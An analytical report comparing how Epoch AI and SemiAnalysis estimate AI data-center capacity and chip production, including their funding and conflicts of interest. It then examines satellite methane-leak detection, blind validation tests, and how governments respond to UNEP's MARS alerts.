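Supporters of paid research say its providers can afford more images, which is plausible but hard to confirm. If an image costs $1,000, monthly images of Epoch AI's 99 sites would cost about $1.2 million a year, and monthly images of 6,000 facilities would cost $72 million. SemiAnalysis probably relies on cheaper or less frequent images for most of its sites, and it has not said how many sharp images it buys.

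### Who pays for Epoch AI

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more. Coefficient Giving has given about $47.8 million since 2022, or roughly 96% of the donations with a stated amount. Its latest grant, in October 2026, was $22.7 million, and in March it gave $2.74 million for the public data center tracker. Smaller donors include the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the investor Jaan Tallinn.

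This dependence makes the tracker vulnerable if Coefficient Giving's priorities change. It could also tempt a nonprofit to please its funder, though there is no evidence that the funder has altered an estimate. Coefficient Giving has a practical reason to want accurate numbers, because it uses Epoch AI's data to analyze when advanced AI will arrive, and that analysis guides its grants.

Epoch AI also works for companies whose data centers it tracks. OpenAI paid it to develop FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Google DeepMind and xAI commissioned evaluations of their models, and Anthropic was a client for a small pilot. Other clients include the investment firm Bridgewater and a fund of Sequoia Capital. Most of the work for AI companies concerned benchmarks and evaluations, but Google DeepMind also commissioned a report on whether shortages of power, chips or data could slow AI's growth.

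Epoch AI doesn't publish the fees for its paid work. It reports raising $10.3 million from donors and collaborators in 2025 (Epoch AI, 2026), and the donations listed for that year add up to nearly $10 million. If the total includes those donations in full, paid work brought in at most a few hundred thousand dollars. It could have brought in more if the total counts only part of a multi-year grant.

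Before accepting a client, Epoch AI asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes. It also promises to disclose sponsorship, though it admits it made a mistake in how it disclosed OpenAI's funding of the FrontierMath benchmark. OpenAI was also the only AI company with access to the benchmark, which reduced confidence in the scores of OpenAI's models. The FrontierMath arrangement is the clearest documented conflict of interest at either organization, but it did not involve the chip or data center estimates.

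### A paid estimate inside a free database

The nonprofit Epoch AI, for example, draws on a commercial supplier's estimate for its figure for Huawei's chips. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a SemiAnalysis article with a paid section, estimated in September 2025 that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascend chips that year, including 653,000 910Cs.

Epoch AI mostly followed this estimate and settled on about 600,000 910Cs, though Bloomberg had reported only about 300,000. The conversion then gives:

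600,000 × 0.77 ≈ 460,000 H100e

The 910Cs account for 87% of the 530,000 H100e in Epoch AI's total for Huawei in 2025. With Bloomberg's figure, they would provide about 230,000 H100e and the total would be around 300,000. Epoch's choice of SemiAnalysis's figure over Bloomberg's thus added more than 200,000 H100e. This is only about 1% of the world's chip stock, but it makes a large difference to estimates of China's stock.

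The Horinger analysis used this estimate, and ChinaTalk also used Epoch AI data, so similar Huawei figures in all these places might come mainly from one source.

Patel and colleagues did publish enough to show that their estimate was physically possible. A 910C uses two dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) and a 910B uses one, so with the 152,000 910Bs in the estimate, Huawei needed:

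2 × 653,000 + 152,000 ≈ 1.46 million dies

Huawei had reportedly obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC, in violation of export controls, and China had reportedly bought enough foreign memory for 1.6 million 910Cs. Those supplies would have been enough for 400,000 or 900,000 910Cs as well, so an outsider would need the evidence behind the production model to confirm the estimate of 653,000.

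Epoch AI also borrows smaller inputs. SemiAnalysis doesn't publish its count of Trainium chips, so You and colleagues measured the bars in one of its charts to estimate how fast production had grown. A SemiAnalysis figure for the PUE of a typical rented data center also helped Epoch AI choose its usual peak PUE of 1.4. Epoch AI documents these borrowings, but readers can't check the original work.

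### Whether customers or outsiders catch more errors

Defenders of paid research argue that clients will leave a firm whose numbers are wrong. SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, said in an interview published by Versolexis that his first dataset now had more competitors and would become a commodity if he didn't keep improving it. Competition does put pressure on firms, but to be detailed and fast as well as accurate. Clients may take years to learn whether a forecast was right.

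On November 13, 2026, SemiAnalysis cut its forecasts of spending on AI chips, 11 days after the previous version, according to *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026). The figure for 2029 fell by 41%, and the total for 2027 to 2030 fell by about $1.6 trillion. The estimates for 2026 hardly changed, so the cut is weak evidence of how well the firm counts existing chips, and it may reflect new information. But people without access to the model had to learn about the revision from another newsletter, which also has a paywall.

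An older SemiAnalysis forecast may have been wrong. Patel and colleagues expected China to make only enough memory for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026, assuming no smuggling. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026. Subtracting its earlier figures of 50,000 for 2024 and 600,000 for 2025 leaves about 257,000 for the first quarter of 2026 alone. Huawei may still have had foreign memory or sold chips it made in 2025, or Epoch AI's estimate may be too high. SemiAnalysis may well have updated its forecast for clients, but the public can't check the accuracy of a revision it hasn't seen.

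Epoch AI's mistakes are much easier to find, so its longer list of known errors doesn't show that it makes more of them. In January 2026, it recorded a bug that had made its Nvidia code use higher prices than intended. On the same day, it raised its estimate of Google's TPU computing capacity by 36%, after experts suggested that Google had switched to newer chips sooner than Epoch AI had assumed.

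The case for openness would be stronger if Epoch AI's corrections had depended more on people auditing its public files and less on insiders or new disclosures. Epoch AI says it found the Nvidia bug itself. The large Trainium correction followed an announcement by Amazon, and an industry expert supplied the information that reduced the estimate for Meta's Prometheus. Still, the expert could probably spot the Prometheus error because Epoch AI had published its assumptions about each building, whereas only clients can see an error in a private model.

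Readers may be unable to repeat some steps even when the files are open. The Federation of American Scientists notes that Epoch AI publishes its method but doesn't explain in detail how to analyze the images. A reader can easily repeat the division that turns megawatts into chips, but may not recognize a cooling tower in an image.

### Conflicts of interest and trading

SemiAnalysis tells investors that its data center model can help with "positioning," or deciding what to buy or sell. Trading on purchased research is ordinary, but clients can act before others know. The November revision cut the forecast of Nvidia's data center computing revenue by 22% for the first of four years and 66% for the last. The 456X Semi-AI summary appeared three days after clients could have seen the change.

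SemiAnalysis is also moving closer to the investment business. It bought Citrini Research, an investment research firm, in September 2026, according to *本轮AI牛市两大“网红”合并！SemiAnalysis收购Citrini*, a Chinese article by 董 based on Bloomberg's reporting. Earlier that year, a Citrini report had set off a sharp fall in software companies' shares. Citrini's founder, who is staying on as its chief executive, reportedly plans to start a fund, though he declined to comment.

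Companies that SemiAnalysis covers also support its free work. CoreWeave, Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and others have donated hardware worth more than $50 million for InferenceX, according to 龙's Chinese account of an interview with Patel, *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场*. The donations let SemiAnalysis test more than 15 types of chips, which few independent groups could afford, but they also give it a reason to stay on good terms with the donors.

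Some evidence suggests that SemiAnalysis still criticizes powerful companies. LongPort reports that Jensen Huang spent five minutes on stage explaining an InferenceX evaluation, and that Patel published a negative report on Nvidia's Rubin chip a few days later. This counts against the idea that praise or hardware secures favorable coverage, though one report can't rule out a subtler bias.

SemiAnalysis also takes policy positions. Patel and colleagues called for stricter controls on memory exports to China in the same article where they identified memory as Huawei's main bottleneck. They stated this view openly, so readers can take it into account. Epoch AI says it does not lobby or make policy recommendations.

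Epoch AI invests part of its funds in shares of semiconductor and AI companies, so it could gain or lose money if one of its estimates moved the market. It discloses that it holds these investments but not their size. There is no sign that these investments have influenced its work, and its free data at least reach investors and the public at the same time.

### Who uses the free data

Epoch AI says its data is under a Creative Commons license that lets anyone copy and redistribute it, provided they give credit. When the data center database opened, Epoch AI (2025) also released the satellite images it had commissioned. Local officials, students and hedge funds can all use them for free.

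Both groups also give governments information privately. Epoch AI has briefed members of the US Congress and advised the EU AI Office, and it says it can't always publish its advice on sensitive subjects. SemiAnalysis says that in January 2025 it privately disclosed a suspected scheme to smuggle memory into China, before writing about it publicly.

Most of the evidence about the free data's influence comes from Epoch AI's own survey. In late 2025 it asked readers for examples of how its work had informed decisions, "even tiny ones," and later published ten favorable replies. It didn't report how many people answered, so the replies can't show how common such uses are. One reply came from Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, Epoch AI's main funder. Several other respondents praised Epoch AI's work on benchmarks or said they often cited it.

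Only one of the ten, Philip Fox of the KIRA Center, mentioned its tracking of computing hardware. He said a report on Germany's AI computing strategy had relied heavily on the GPU clusters dataset and had informed conversations with senior policymakers. He didn't say whether any decision had changed as a result. The survey came too early to test the data center and chip sales databases.

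## How satellites find and measure methane leaks

Satellites can find methane leaks because the gas absorbs particular infrared wavelengths of sunlight. Analysts use the amount of methane in the plume and the wind speed to estimate how fast the gas is escaping. Researchers have checked these estimates by releasing known amounts of gas and having teams measure the releases without being told the amounts. In the largest test, during 2025, satellites designed to detect methane found 92–100% of the releases in clear weather, and most estimates were within 50% of the true rate. Data-center estimates appear to have had no comparable test.

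Methane traps about 80 times as much heat as carbon dioxide over 20 years but stays in the air for only about a decade, according to the UN press release *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (UNRIC, 2026). Stopping a large leak therefore slows warming quickly. Satellite monitoring focuses on super-emitters, single sites that release unusually large amounts. The Canadian company GHGSat sets the threshold at 100 kilograms per hour, according to *GHGSat 2025 report reveals widespread methane emissions and reporting gaps* (SpaceQ, 2026).

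### From sunlight to a plume

Sunlight passes through the atmosphere, reflects off the ground and passes back up through the atmosphere to the satellite. Methane absorbs some of it at infrared wavelengths near 1,650 and 2,300 nanometers. The ground under a plume therefore looks slightly darker at those wavelengths than at neighboring ones. Software measures the difference in each pixel and converts it into an amount of methane.

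Some minerals and building materials also look dark at these wavelengths, so an instrument that can distinguish wavelengths close together is more likely to tell them from methane. GHGSat's satellites can distinguish wavelengths 0.3 nanometers apart, while Sentinel-2, the European mission that also shows data centers under construction, has only two broad bands useful for detecting methane. These details come from the supplement to Reuland and colleagues' *Unlocking credible space-based methane sensing through a year-long single-blind test* (2026), which reports the 2025 test.

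No single instrument is good at both searching the world and identifying a facility. TROPOMI, on a European satellite, scans a strip 2,600 kilometers wide and covers most of the planet every day, but each pixel measures 5.5 by 7 kilometers (*Machine Learning for Methane Detection and Quantification from Space*, 2024), so one pixel can contain an entire oil field. A GHGSat satellite has pixels 25 meters across, usually fine enough to show which facility is leaking, but each image covers only about 12 by 12 kilometers, so someone has to choose the target in advance.

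### Who runs the satellites

| Provider | What it does | Who pays | Who gets the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GHGSat | Runs 16 satellites | Customers | Subscribers and some scientific partners |
| Kayrros, a French company | Analyzes images from public satellites | Customers | Customers |
| Carbon Mapper, an American nonprofit | Finds leaks with the Tanager satellites, which the company Planet Labs builds and operates | A public-private partnership | Anyone, after 30 days |
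| MethaneSAT, part of the nonprofit Environmental Defense Fund | Measured methane across whole regions until June 2025 | Donors | Anyone, for published scenes |
| Space agencies | Run Sentinel-2, Landsat, EMIT (US), EnMAP (Germany), PRISMA (Italy) and others | Taxpayers | Anyone, in some cases on request |

MethaneSAT launched in 2024 and failed in June 2025. There was no second MethaneSAT, so its regional measurements ended. GHGSat has enough satellites to lose one and keep nearly all of its capacity. In 2026 it retired one satellite and launched two.

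The failure is weak evidence about whether donors are reliable, because it was technical and a government's only satellite could fail too. Donor funding matters more after a failure, because a nonprofit has to persuade donors to fund the same project twice, while a company can pay for a replacement out of sales.

The archive is still useful. MethaneSAT published more than 180 scenes in 2025, and its data showed that the emissions intensity on the Texas side of the Permian Basin, a huge oil and gas region, was more than twice that on the New Mexico side. But nobody can repeat the measurement with the same instrument to see whether the gap has narrowed. The 2025 test can't show how accurate MethaneSAT was either, because its team submitted no results for the 12 gas releases that Reuland and colleagues made for it, and the researchers never learned why.

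Carbon Mapper also depended on one satellite until its second, Tanager-2, launched in October 2026. California's governor promoted the launch as part of a state methane program, according to Newsroom America. Schmeisser and Gordon (2026), in *The More We Look, the More We Find*, expect Tanager-2 to improve coverage greatly and note that better detection may raise emissions estimates.

Epoch AI relies on donors too, but the loss of one satellite would do little harm to its work because it can buy images from several companies.

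### Calculating the leak rate

The usual formula is:

Leak rate = effective wind speed × excess methane in the plume ÷ plume length

Dividing the mass by the length gives the amount of gas in each meter of plume, and the wind speed tells how many meters blow away each second. "Length" usually means the square root of the area that the plume covers. The effective wind speed is lower than the wind that weather models give for 10 meters above the ground, partly because air moves more slowly near the surface. Kayrros and several other teams in the 2025 test used this conversion:

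Effective wind speed = 0.34 × wind at 10 meters + 0.44 meters per second

GHGSat's own validation study gives realistic numbers for an example. Ramier and colleagues (2026), in *Performance validation of the GHGSat Methane Constellation via controlled releases*, found that GHGSat has a 50% chance of detecting a leak of 99 kilograms per hour in a wind of 3 meters per second. If such a plume has a length of 200 meters (an assumption for this example), it contains about 3.8 kilograms of excess methane:

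Effective wind speed: 0.34 × 3 + 0.44 = 1.46 meters per second

Leak rate: 1.46 × 3.8 ÷ 200 ≈ 0.028 kilograms per second, or 100 kilograms per hour

Spreading 3.8 kilograms of methane over 40,000 square meters adds about 0.1 grams per square meter. The air above each square meter normally holds roughly 11 grams, so the satellite has to detect an increase of less than 1%. That is slightly below the typical noise in one GHGSat pixel, which helps explain why the company misses half of such leaks. It can find the rest because a plume has a dense core and covers many neighboring pixels.

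If the real wind was 4 meters per second, the effective speed would be 1.80 meters per second and the leak rate 123 kilograms per hour. At 2 meters per second, the leak rate would be 77 kilograms per hour. An error of a third in the wind therefore changes the leak rate by 23%. If a team uses the 10-meter wind without converting it to an effective speed, the same error changes its leak rate by a full third.

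Teams rarely have a wind gauge at the site, so they take wind data from weather models. In the 2025 test, the modeled winds agreed only weakly to moderately with the measured winds. But Ramier and colleagues found that on-site wind measurements improved GHGSat's estimates only a little, so wind is probably not the main source of error for every system.

### Leaks that satellites miss

Small leaks are the most obvious gap in what satellites detect. Heath (2026), in *Satellites accurately detect methane emissions in large-scale test*, reports that detection becomes reliable between 50 and 200 kilograms per hour in ideal conditions. Detection is harder in everyday conditions. Reuland and colleagues looked at 762 leaks that Tanager-1 had found in the Permian Basin. Small leaks should outnumber large ones there, but the counts dropped off for leaks below 200–400 kilograms per hour, which suggests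 that the satellite was missing many small leaks.

Sentinel-2 and Landsat can detect only much larger leaks. In the first blind test of satellites, *Single-blind validation of space-based point-source detection and quantification of onshore methane emissions*, the smallest release that teams found with them was 1,400 kilograms per hour. The researchers left TROPOMI out of the 2025 test because their equipment could not release methane fast enough for it to detect.

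Clouds block the light, and even in the Arizona desert, GHGSat set aside 42 of its 102 images of the test site because of them. These satellites also can't detect methane at night, when there is no sunlight to reflect. Open water absorbs most infrared light, so an offshore platform is hard to monitor unless the satellite can point toward the sun's glint on the water.

Short leaks are easy to miss because most satellites take only a snapshot. Tanager-1 could photograph the test site about once a week, so a two-hour release at a random time would have had about a 1% chance (2 hours out of 168) of coinciding with an image. Weather satellites that stay above one part of the Earth can watch almost continuously, but they detect only very large releases. *Coordinated satellite, aircraft, and ground-based observations of a large transient methane release* describes a trial in which researchers used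 nine satellites, including three of these weather satellites, to observe the emptying of an American gas pipeline.

A clear image with no plume in it is therefore only weak evidence that a site isn't leaking.

### The blind tests

For the 2025 test, researchers from Stanford and the University of Michigan timed 481 releases at Casa Grande, Arizona, to coincide with passes of 11 satellites. They piped natural gas from trailers through flow meters and usually released it for 8 to 12 minutes so that a plume could form. About a third of the time they released nothing. Fifteen teams knew the location but not whether gas was flowing or how much. The teams had 30 days after each quarter to submit their answers, and the researchers rejected answers that arrived after they had revealed the true rates.

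The researchers also checked their own measurements by comparing the gas they had bought over the year, about 50 tonnes, with the metered releases and known small leaks. These accounted for at least 98.5% of the gas.

A German version of Stanford's press release, idw's *Spezielle Sensoren erfassen Methanwolken bei klarem Wetter nahezu lückenlos* (2026), gives the detection rates in clear weather:

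| Type of satellite | Releases detected |
|---|---|
| Designed for methane (GHGSat, Tanager-1) | 92–100% |
| Designed for other work but adapted (EnMAP, PRISMA and others) | 62–88% |
| General land scanners (Sentinel-2, Landsat) | 29–37% |

False alarms depended heavily on the team. Methods based on AI reported gas in 58 of 302 blank scenes (19%), compared with 13 of 317 (4%) for other methods. All 58 of the AI false alarms came from three companies, and most were in Sentinel-2 images, where teams made very different tradeoffs between missed leaks and false alarms. The "79 percent" false alarms from AI in the press release can't be the error rate, and is probably a misstatement of AI's share of all the false alarms.

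| Team, using Sentinel-2 | Releases detected | False alarms in blank scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Orbio Earth | 38 of 50 | 23 of 42 |
| Momentick | 37 of 69 | 12 of 63 |
| Kayrros | 12 of 69 | 0 of 62 |
| MARS | 1 of 63 | 0 of 59 |

MARS also uses AI, but its analysts check what the software finds. It raised no false alarms in 102 blank scenes across all the satellites it used. Avoiding false alarms meant missing nearly every release in the Sentinel-2 images, though most of those were probably too small for that satellite to detect.

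Most estimates of the leak rate were within 50% of the truth, and according to idw, the overestimates and underestimates largely canceled out. That makes a total for many leaks more reliable than the estimate for any one of them. Individual teams could still be consistently off. Eight teams analyzed images from the EnMAP satellite, and when the true rate rose by 100 kilograms per hour, their estimates rose by an average of 39 to 95 kilograms per hour, depending on the team. Since they all used the same satellite, much of this spread must come from their methods, although each team's figure is uncertain.

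Earlier tests found errors of a similar size. In the first, 75% of estimates were within 50% of the true rate. *Single-blind test of nine methane-sensing satellite systems from three continents* (Sherwin, El Abbadi and colleagues, 2024) reports 82 releases, with 41 misses and no false alarms, and 55% of the estimates were that close. The tests used different satellites and different amounts of gas, so the percentages don't show whether satellites became more or less accurate over time.

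Casa Grande was also an easy place to measure methane. The ground is bright and even, the sun usually shines, and the teams knew exactly where to look. Measuring methane from a landfill in a city is much harder. *Multi-Sensor Methane Mapping in a Unified Framework* (2026) used Tanager-1 images of a landfill in Buenos Aires, where it emphasizes sensitivity and robustness rather than absolute accuracy.

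GHGSat's own study covers more years than the Stanford test but is less independent, because the company organized some of the releases. When a reviewer asked why the study left out false alarms, Ramier and colleagues replied that they had too few blank trials to analyze.

### What a blind test of data-center estimates would need

Epoch AI gives an error factor of 1.4 for most of its power estimates, which is smaller than the typical error for methane. But the methane figure comes from hundreds of trials where the correct answer was known, while Epoch AI's is closer to a judgment.

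A blind test would be possible if operators gave a referee the true power and chip counts for, say, 30 buildings, and the referee added some warehouses and ordinary data centers as blanks. Several teams would then submit estimates from images alone. The true figures would be hard to get. Methane researchers can buy gas and release it, but nobody will build a data center for a test, so companies would have to share figures they normally keep secret. Older buildings might be a reasonable compromise, since their figures are less sensitive.

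Trackers could run a simpler test without help from companies by giving several analysts the same images and comparing their answers. Data Foundation's *Methane Plume Detection and Quantification Intercomparison Analysis Based on EMIT Measurements* (2026) does this for methane, comparing methods on images from one NASA instrument. This can reveal disagreement between analysts, but not a mistake they all make.

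Methane monitoring also has shared facilities and rules. The Stanford team followed a published test protocol from a center at Colorado State University, where Day, Levin and Zimmerle have worked on a system that can release enough gas for satellites to detect. Data-center trackers would have to agree on basic definitions before they could share facilities and rules, such as whether a figure means IT power or total power.

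### How MARS produces an alert

The UN Environment Programme's alert system, MARS, combines data from more than 30 instruments, according to UNRIC. It has no satellites of its own, and most of its work is narrowing down where to look for leaks.

In the process UNEP describes, analysts first average data from wide-area instruments such as TROPOMI to find regions with unusually high methane. They then search existing high-resolution images of those regions, or request new ones from satellites such as EnMAP and PRISMA, until they can trace the gas to a facility. AI models then monitor new images of the region for further plumes.

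*UNEP's IMEO engagement* (Irakulis Loitxate, 2026) reports that MARS processed nearly 300,000 images in 2025 and found 9,987 plumes, or about one for every 30 images. According to UNRIC, AI lets analysts handle 12 to 15 times as much data and had flagged 80–85% of the confirmed plumes before an expert looked. Analysts presumably found the rest themselves.

Analysts review every AI detection before MARS sends an alert. MARS covers so many images that even a low rate of false alarms would be a serious problem. If software alone raised false alarms in 19% of the images without a plume, as the AI methods did in Arizona, MARS would have had around 55,000 false alarms in 2025, more than five for every real plume. This estimate is rough because the Arizona teams were checking a single known spot. The lack of false alarms in 102 blank scenes is encouraging, but a true rate of up to about 3% would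 also fit that result.

MARS doesn't send an alert for every confirmed plume. As of February 2026, a plume had to be no more than 15 days old and come from an identifiable source in the oil and gas industry. MARS had sent notifications for 6,164 of the 21,140 plumes it had detected since 2023. In *Three years of UNEP's Methane Alert and Response System*, Irakulis-Loitxate, Demeter and colleagues (2026) announced that alerts for coal and waste would begin during 2026.

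The alert goes to a contact the government has chosen or, if there is none, to the country's representative at UNEP. The operator also gets an alert if it belongs to UNEP's oil and gas partnership. When someone reports that a leak has stopped, analysts can check with new images from EnMAP and PRISMA, or with GHGSat images that the UK Space Agency provides.

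## What methane alerts have changed

Governments and companies leave most methane alerts unanswered. The response rate for MARS rose from 1% in 2024 to 12% in October 2025, but only to 13% by July 2026. By November 2026 UNEP had confirmed that emissions from 46 large sources stopped or shrank after an alert. In a few of these cases the alert very probably led to the repair. For most of the others, the published evidence can't show whether the leak would have ended anyway.

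### From alert to confirmed repair

UNEP usually sends an alert within a week of the satellite image, after its analysts have confirmed the plume and traced it to a facility. *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*, a guide that the International Energy Agency prepared with UNEP, proposes a timetable for the response. Its strictest deadlines apply to leaks above 5 tonnes per hour, the largest quarter of those MARS has detected.

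| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Open a case and rank its urgency | Government | 24 hours |
| Contact the operator | Government | 24 hours |
| Find the source, repair it or plan a repair, and report back | Operator | 10 days |
| Check the reply and inspect the site if necessary | Government | 10 days |
| Record the event and inform UNEP | Government | 8 days |

That adds up to 30 days. The limit is 60 or 90 days for less urgent leaks. The timetable isn't binding, and an operator that needs a shutdown or a large investment to stop a leak only has to produce a plan in that time.

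MARS counts an alert as answered once the government's contact sends information about the event, even if nobody has repaired anything. If an operator searches the site and finds no leak, the IEA guide advises officials not to treat that as proof of a false alarm, because the leak may have been brief and MARS is very rarely wrong. MARS raised no false alarms in the Arizona test.

UNEP checks reported repairs against later images, but one clean image proves little if the source leaks on and off. MARS alerts include a measure of persistence, the share of good images from the past six months in which analysts saw a plume. Suppose that share is 90% and the images are independent of each other. If the leak continues, the chance of two clean images in a row is:

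0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

For a source that shows up in only 20% of images, the chance of five clean images in a row is:

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

It would take 14 clean images to bring that below 5%, or about three months at one good image a week. Confirmation is therefore much easier for steady leaks than for occasional ones.

### What the totals count

UNEP's announcements give this series:

| Date | Alerts sent so far | Response rate | Sources mitigated so far |
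|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | over 3,500 | 12% | 25 in 10 countries |
| May 2026 | no new figure | 12% (for 2025) | 41 in 11 countries |
| July 2026 | over 5,000 | 13% | over 40 |
| November 2026 | no new figure | no new figure | 46 in 13 countries |

The 2025 figures come from AZERTAC's *Better data driving action on methane emissions, but more work needed*. UNEP had recorded 19 of the 25 cases in the preceding year, according to Energy Connects' *Polluters Are Starting to Heed to UN Methane Warnings*. The May count comes from Baker's *UN satellite programme curbs more than 40 methane ‘super-emitters’ since 2023* (2026), and the July figures come from Global Issues' *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026), a UN News article. UNEP announced the total of 46 at the COP31 climate conference. Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions equivalent to taking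 26 million cars* (2026) reports that the five newest cases were in Canada, Iraq, Kazakhstan and Mexico.

It is tempting to divide 46 by 5,000 and conclude that fewer than 1% of alerts lead to a repair. But one source can trigger many alerts, and nobody can repair the same leak 30 times. Irakulis-Loitxate and colleagues, who run the system, give better numbers for early 2026. MARS had by then sent notifications of more than 5,600 plumes from over 1,500 sources, or almost four plumes per source. Operators and governments had explained the cause and status of more than 170 sources, and nearly 25 were fully mitigated:

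25 ÷ 1,500 ≈ 1.7% of the sources in alerts

25 ÷ 170 ≈ 15% of the sources with an explanation

Even the 1.7% figure isn't a repair rate, because many of the sources needed no repair. According to the feedback, most plumes came from short, permitted events such as planned maintenance or emergency releases. Other operators had made temporary fixes or needed months or years for a permanent one, and UNEP doesn't yet count these cases as fully mitigated. But the feedback covers only about 11% of the sources, and an operator with a permit probably finds it easier to reply than one with a broken valve. The share of sources needing repair could therefore be higher among the other 89%.

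The response rate also counts sources, although UNEP often describes it as a share of alerts. New Energy World's *More tools launched to get a grip on methane emissions* (2026) gives the formula:

Response rate = sources with a response ÷ sources in alerts, over 12 months

UNEP's most striking claim is that the mitigation so far equals taking 26 million cars off the road for a year. This seems to count gas that escaped before the leaks stopped. According to Baker, the first 41 sources had released about 1.2 million tonnes of methane since early 2023. UNEP put the five newest at 125,000 tonnes and equated that with nearly 2.5 million cars, so the conversion is easy to recover:

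125,000 tonnes ÷ 2.5 million cars = 0.05 tonnes per car

26 million cars × 0.05 = 1.3 million tonnes

The past emissions of the 41 sources plus the 125,000 tonnes come to 1.325 million tonnes, practically the same number. The amount of methane the repairs prevented could be smaller or larger, depending on how long each leak would have continued, which UNEP can't observe.

### Why some countries answer and most don't

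By June 2026 ten countries had reached a response rate of 80%. UNEP wants to help others reach it by 2030, with support from Bloomberg Philanthropies, according to Pollution Online's *UNEP, Partners Ramp Up Efforts To Address Major Methane Leaks* (2026). (Global Issues describes the goal as investigating and fixing 80% of major leaks, which would be far more ambitious. The announcement set a target for responses.)

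The clearest difference between countries is whether the government has named somebody to receive the alerts. By early 2026, 24 countries and nine state or provincial governments had done so. In countries with a named contact, nearly a third of the sources got a response in 2025. In the 14 countries that received alerts without having a contact, 2% did, and nine of those countries answered nothing at all. These two rates can average 12% only if about two-thirds of the sources are in countries without a contact:

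⅓ × 32% + ⅔ × 2% ≈ 12%

A few countries with many leaks lower the world rate. If they all named a contact and then did as well as other countries, the rate would rise to about a third, still far below 80%.

Governments without a named contact might not respond as well as those that have one, even if they appointed one. The IEA guide credits named contacts with a "clear effect" on responses, but governments that appoint them probably already care more about methane, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the appointment from the effect of that interest. A contact still plausibly matters, because without one, the email goes to the country's representative at UNEP, who has to work out which ministry to forward it to.

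A contact also needs power over the operator. The guide recommends that governments give somebody clear legal authority to demand a reply, information and repairs. A government can write the procedure into its oil and gas regulations or leave it as advice. Inspectors also need vehicles and gas cameras, which some governments may not have.

Reaching the right company can also be difficult. MARS takes the probable operator from public databases, which can be wrong, and some officials don't have a complete list of their country's oil and gas facilities. The guide suggests that officials collect locations and contact details from companies in advance. Members of UNEP's oil and gas partnership get their alerts directly, but the partnership covers only about 43% of world production, according to EcoPortal's *El PNUMA anuncia en la COP31 el bloqueo de 46 grandes fuentes* (2026).

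Some governments have alerts sent directly to a contact inside the national oil company. This should help find leaks faster, though it also leaves the company to report on itself. Yemen shows that a poor country can answer nearly every alert. Its national operator traced one large plume to several leaking valves and repaired or replaced some of them with the parts it had. This reduced the leak but didn't stop it, and the operator began looking for money to fix the remaining valves.

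### Four places, four outcomes

In Neuquén, Argentina, an operator told provincial authorities that it was burning its waste gas. After a MARS alert, inspectors visited and found that it was venting the gas unburned, which requires a permit there. They gave the company two days to submit proper authorization and ten days to stop venting and install a remote ignition system. Within a few weeks of the alert, satellite images showed a burning flare and no methane plume. Argentina has seven provincial contacts for MARS, according to the IEA, so an alert can go straight to officials who regulate the site.

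By April 2026, operators in Turkmenistan had stopped eight leaks after alerts, a total only Kazakhstan matched, according to Progres.Online's *Limited Response to Methane Emissions Notifications in Turkmenistan* (2026). Turkmenistan also had three of the six sources that UNEP had confirmed as mitigated in 2026 by May. But it gave no feedback on 79% of its nearly 170 sources in 2025, and it still had 11 of the world's 50 largest methane sources, including four of the top ten.

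Progres.Online's *UNEP highlights reaction to methane emissions in Turkmenistan* notes that it isn't publicly clear whether Turkmenistan has a named contact, but it very probably does. Its response rate of 21% means it answered alerts about roughly 36 sources. If it had no contact, the countries without one would need about 1,800 sources in total for their average response rate to be 2%, and MARS had alerted the whole world to only a little over 1,500 in three years. A contact evidently isn't enough to get most alerts answered.

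The largest of the six sources on UNEP's list for early 2026 was a flare that had released the equivalent of 1.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide since 2023, more than three-quarters of the list's total. The emissions stopped when operators sent the gas to a newer facility. Baker traced the flare to the Zubair field near Basra, Iraq. Eni, the lead operator, didn't confirm that it had closed off this source, but said it was running a leak repair campaign at the field and working with UNEP.

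**The United States.** MARS sent alerts about 350 American sources in 2025, more than for any other country, and got responses for about seven of them (2%). No other country left so many sources unexplained. Baker also calls the response rate the lowest of all, which can't be right if nine countries answered nothing. The United States had earlier helped lead the Global Methane Pledge, an international promise to cut methane emissions 30% by 2030, and had worked with UNEP to persuade other governments to name contacts.

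Because the United States, the country with the most sources, has sent so few responses, MARS has almost no record of what happened to the leaks there, and its count of 46 could miss many repairs. Operators may have repaired some of the roughly 343 American leaks without telling UNEP, and many were probably short events.

### Would the leaks have stopped anyway?

Companies have their own reasons to fix leaks, since escaping gas is dangerous and worth money. An investigator therefore has to estimate what would have happened without an alert before crediting it with a repair. Spark Climate Solutions' *Methane Action Needs Coordination Now More Than Ever* calls this the hardest part of measuring progress on methane, because nobody can observe that alternative once the work has begun.

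Single cases can still be persuasive. According to Global Issues, one alert led to the repair of an Algerian leak that had lasted for decades. After decades of leaking, a repair soon after an alert is unlikely to be a coincidence. Neuquén is also a strong case, because the inspectors came in response to the alert and caught the company giving them wrong information. In Kazakhstan, an operator found a leaking valve by listening, looking, smelling and applying soap foam. A routine inspection might have found it later, so the alert may only have saved time.

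The evidence that alerts led to change is much weaker in Iraq. Operators seldom build a gas facility because of an emailed alert, and the newer plant at Zubair may well have been planned before MARS existed. In Turkmenistan, diplomats and environmental groups had pressed the government about methane for years, and the country joined the Global Methane Pledge in December 2023. That pressure may be why operators acted once the alerts showed them where to look.

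Simply comparing emissions before and after an alert would greatly exaggerate the alert's effect. Imagine 100 sources, of which 60 are one-day events and 40 are continuing leaks. If companies fix four of the 40 leaks within a month as part of normal maintenance, 64 of the 100 sources will have stopped by then, even if nobody reads the alerts. UNEP avoids most of this error by asking operators what they did and then checking the images, but it still can't tell a repair prompted by an alert from one already scheduled.

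A better test would compare sites that got alerts with similar sites that didn't. Because MARS has a 15-day limit on the age of a plume, researchers could compare some sources that just made the limit with others that just missed it. They would have to judge the result from images alone, because there would be no replies from operators who never got an alert. Persistent leaks would weaken the comparison because another satellite would soon detect them again and trigger an alert.

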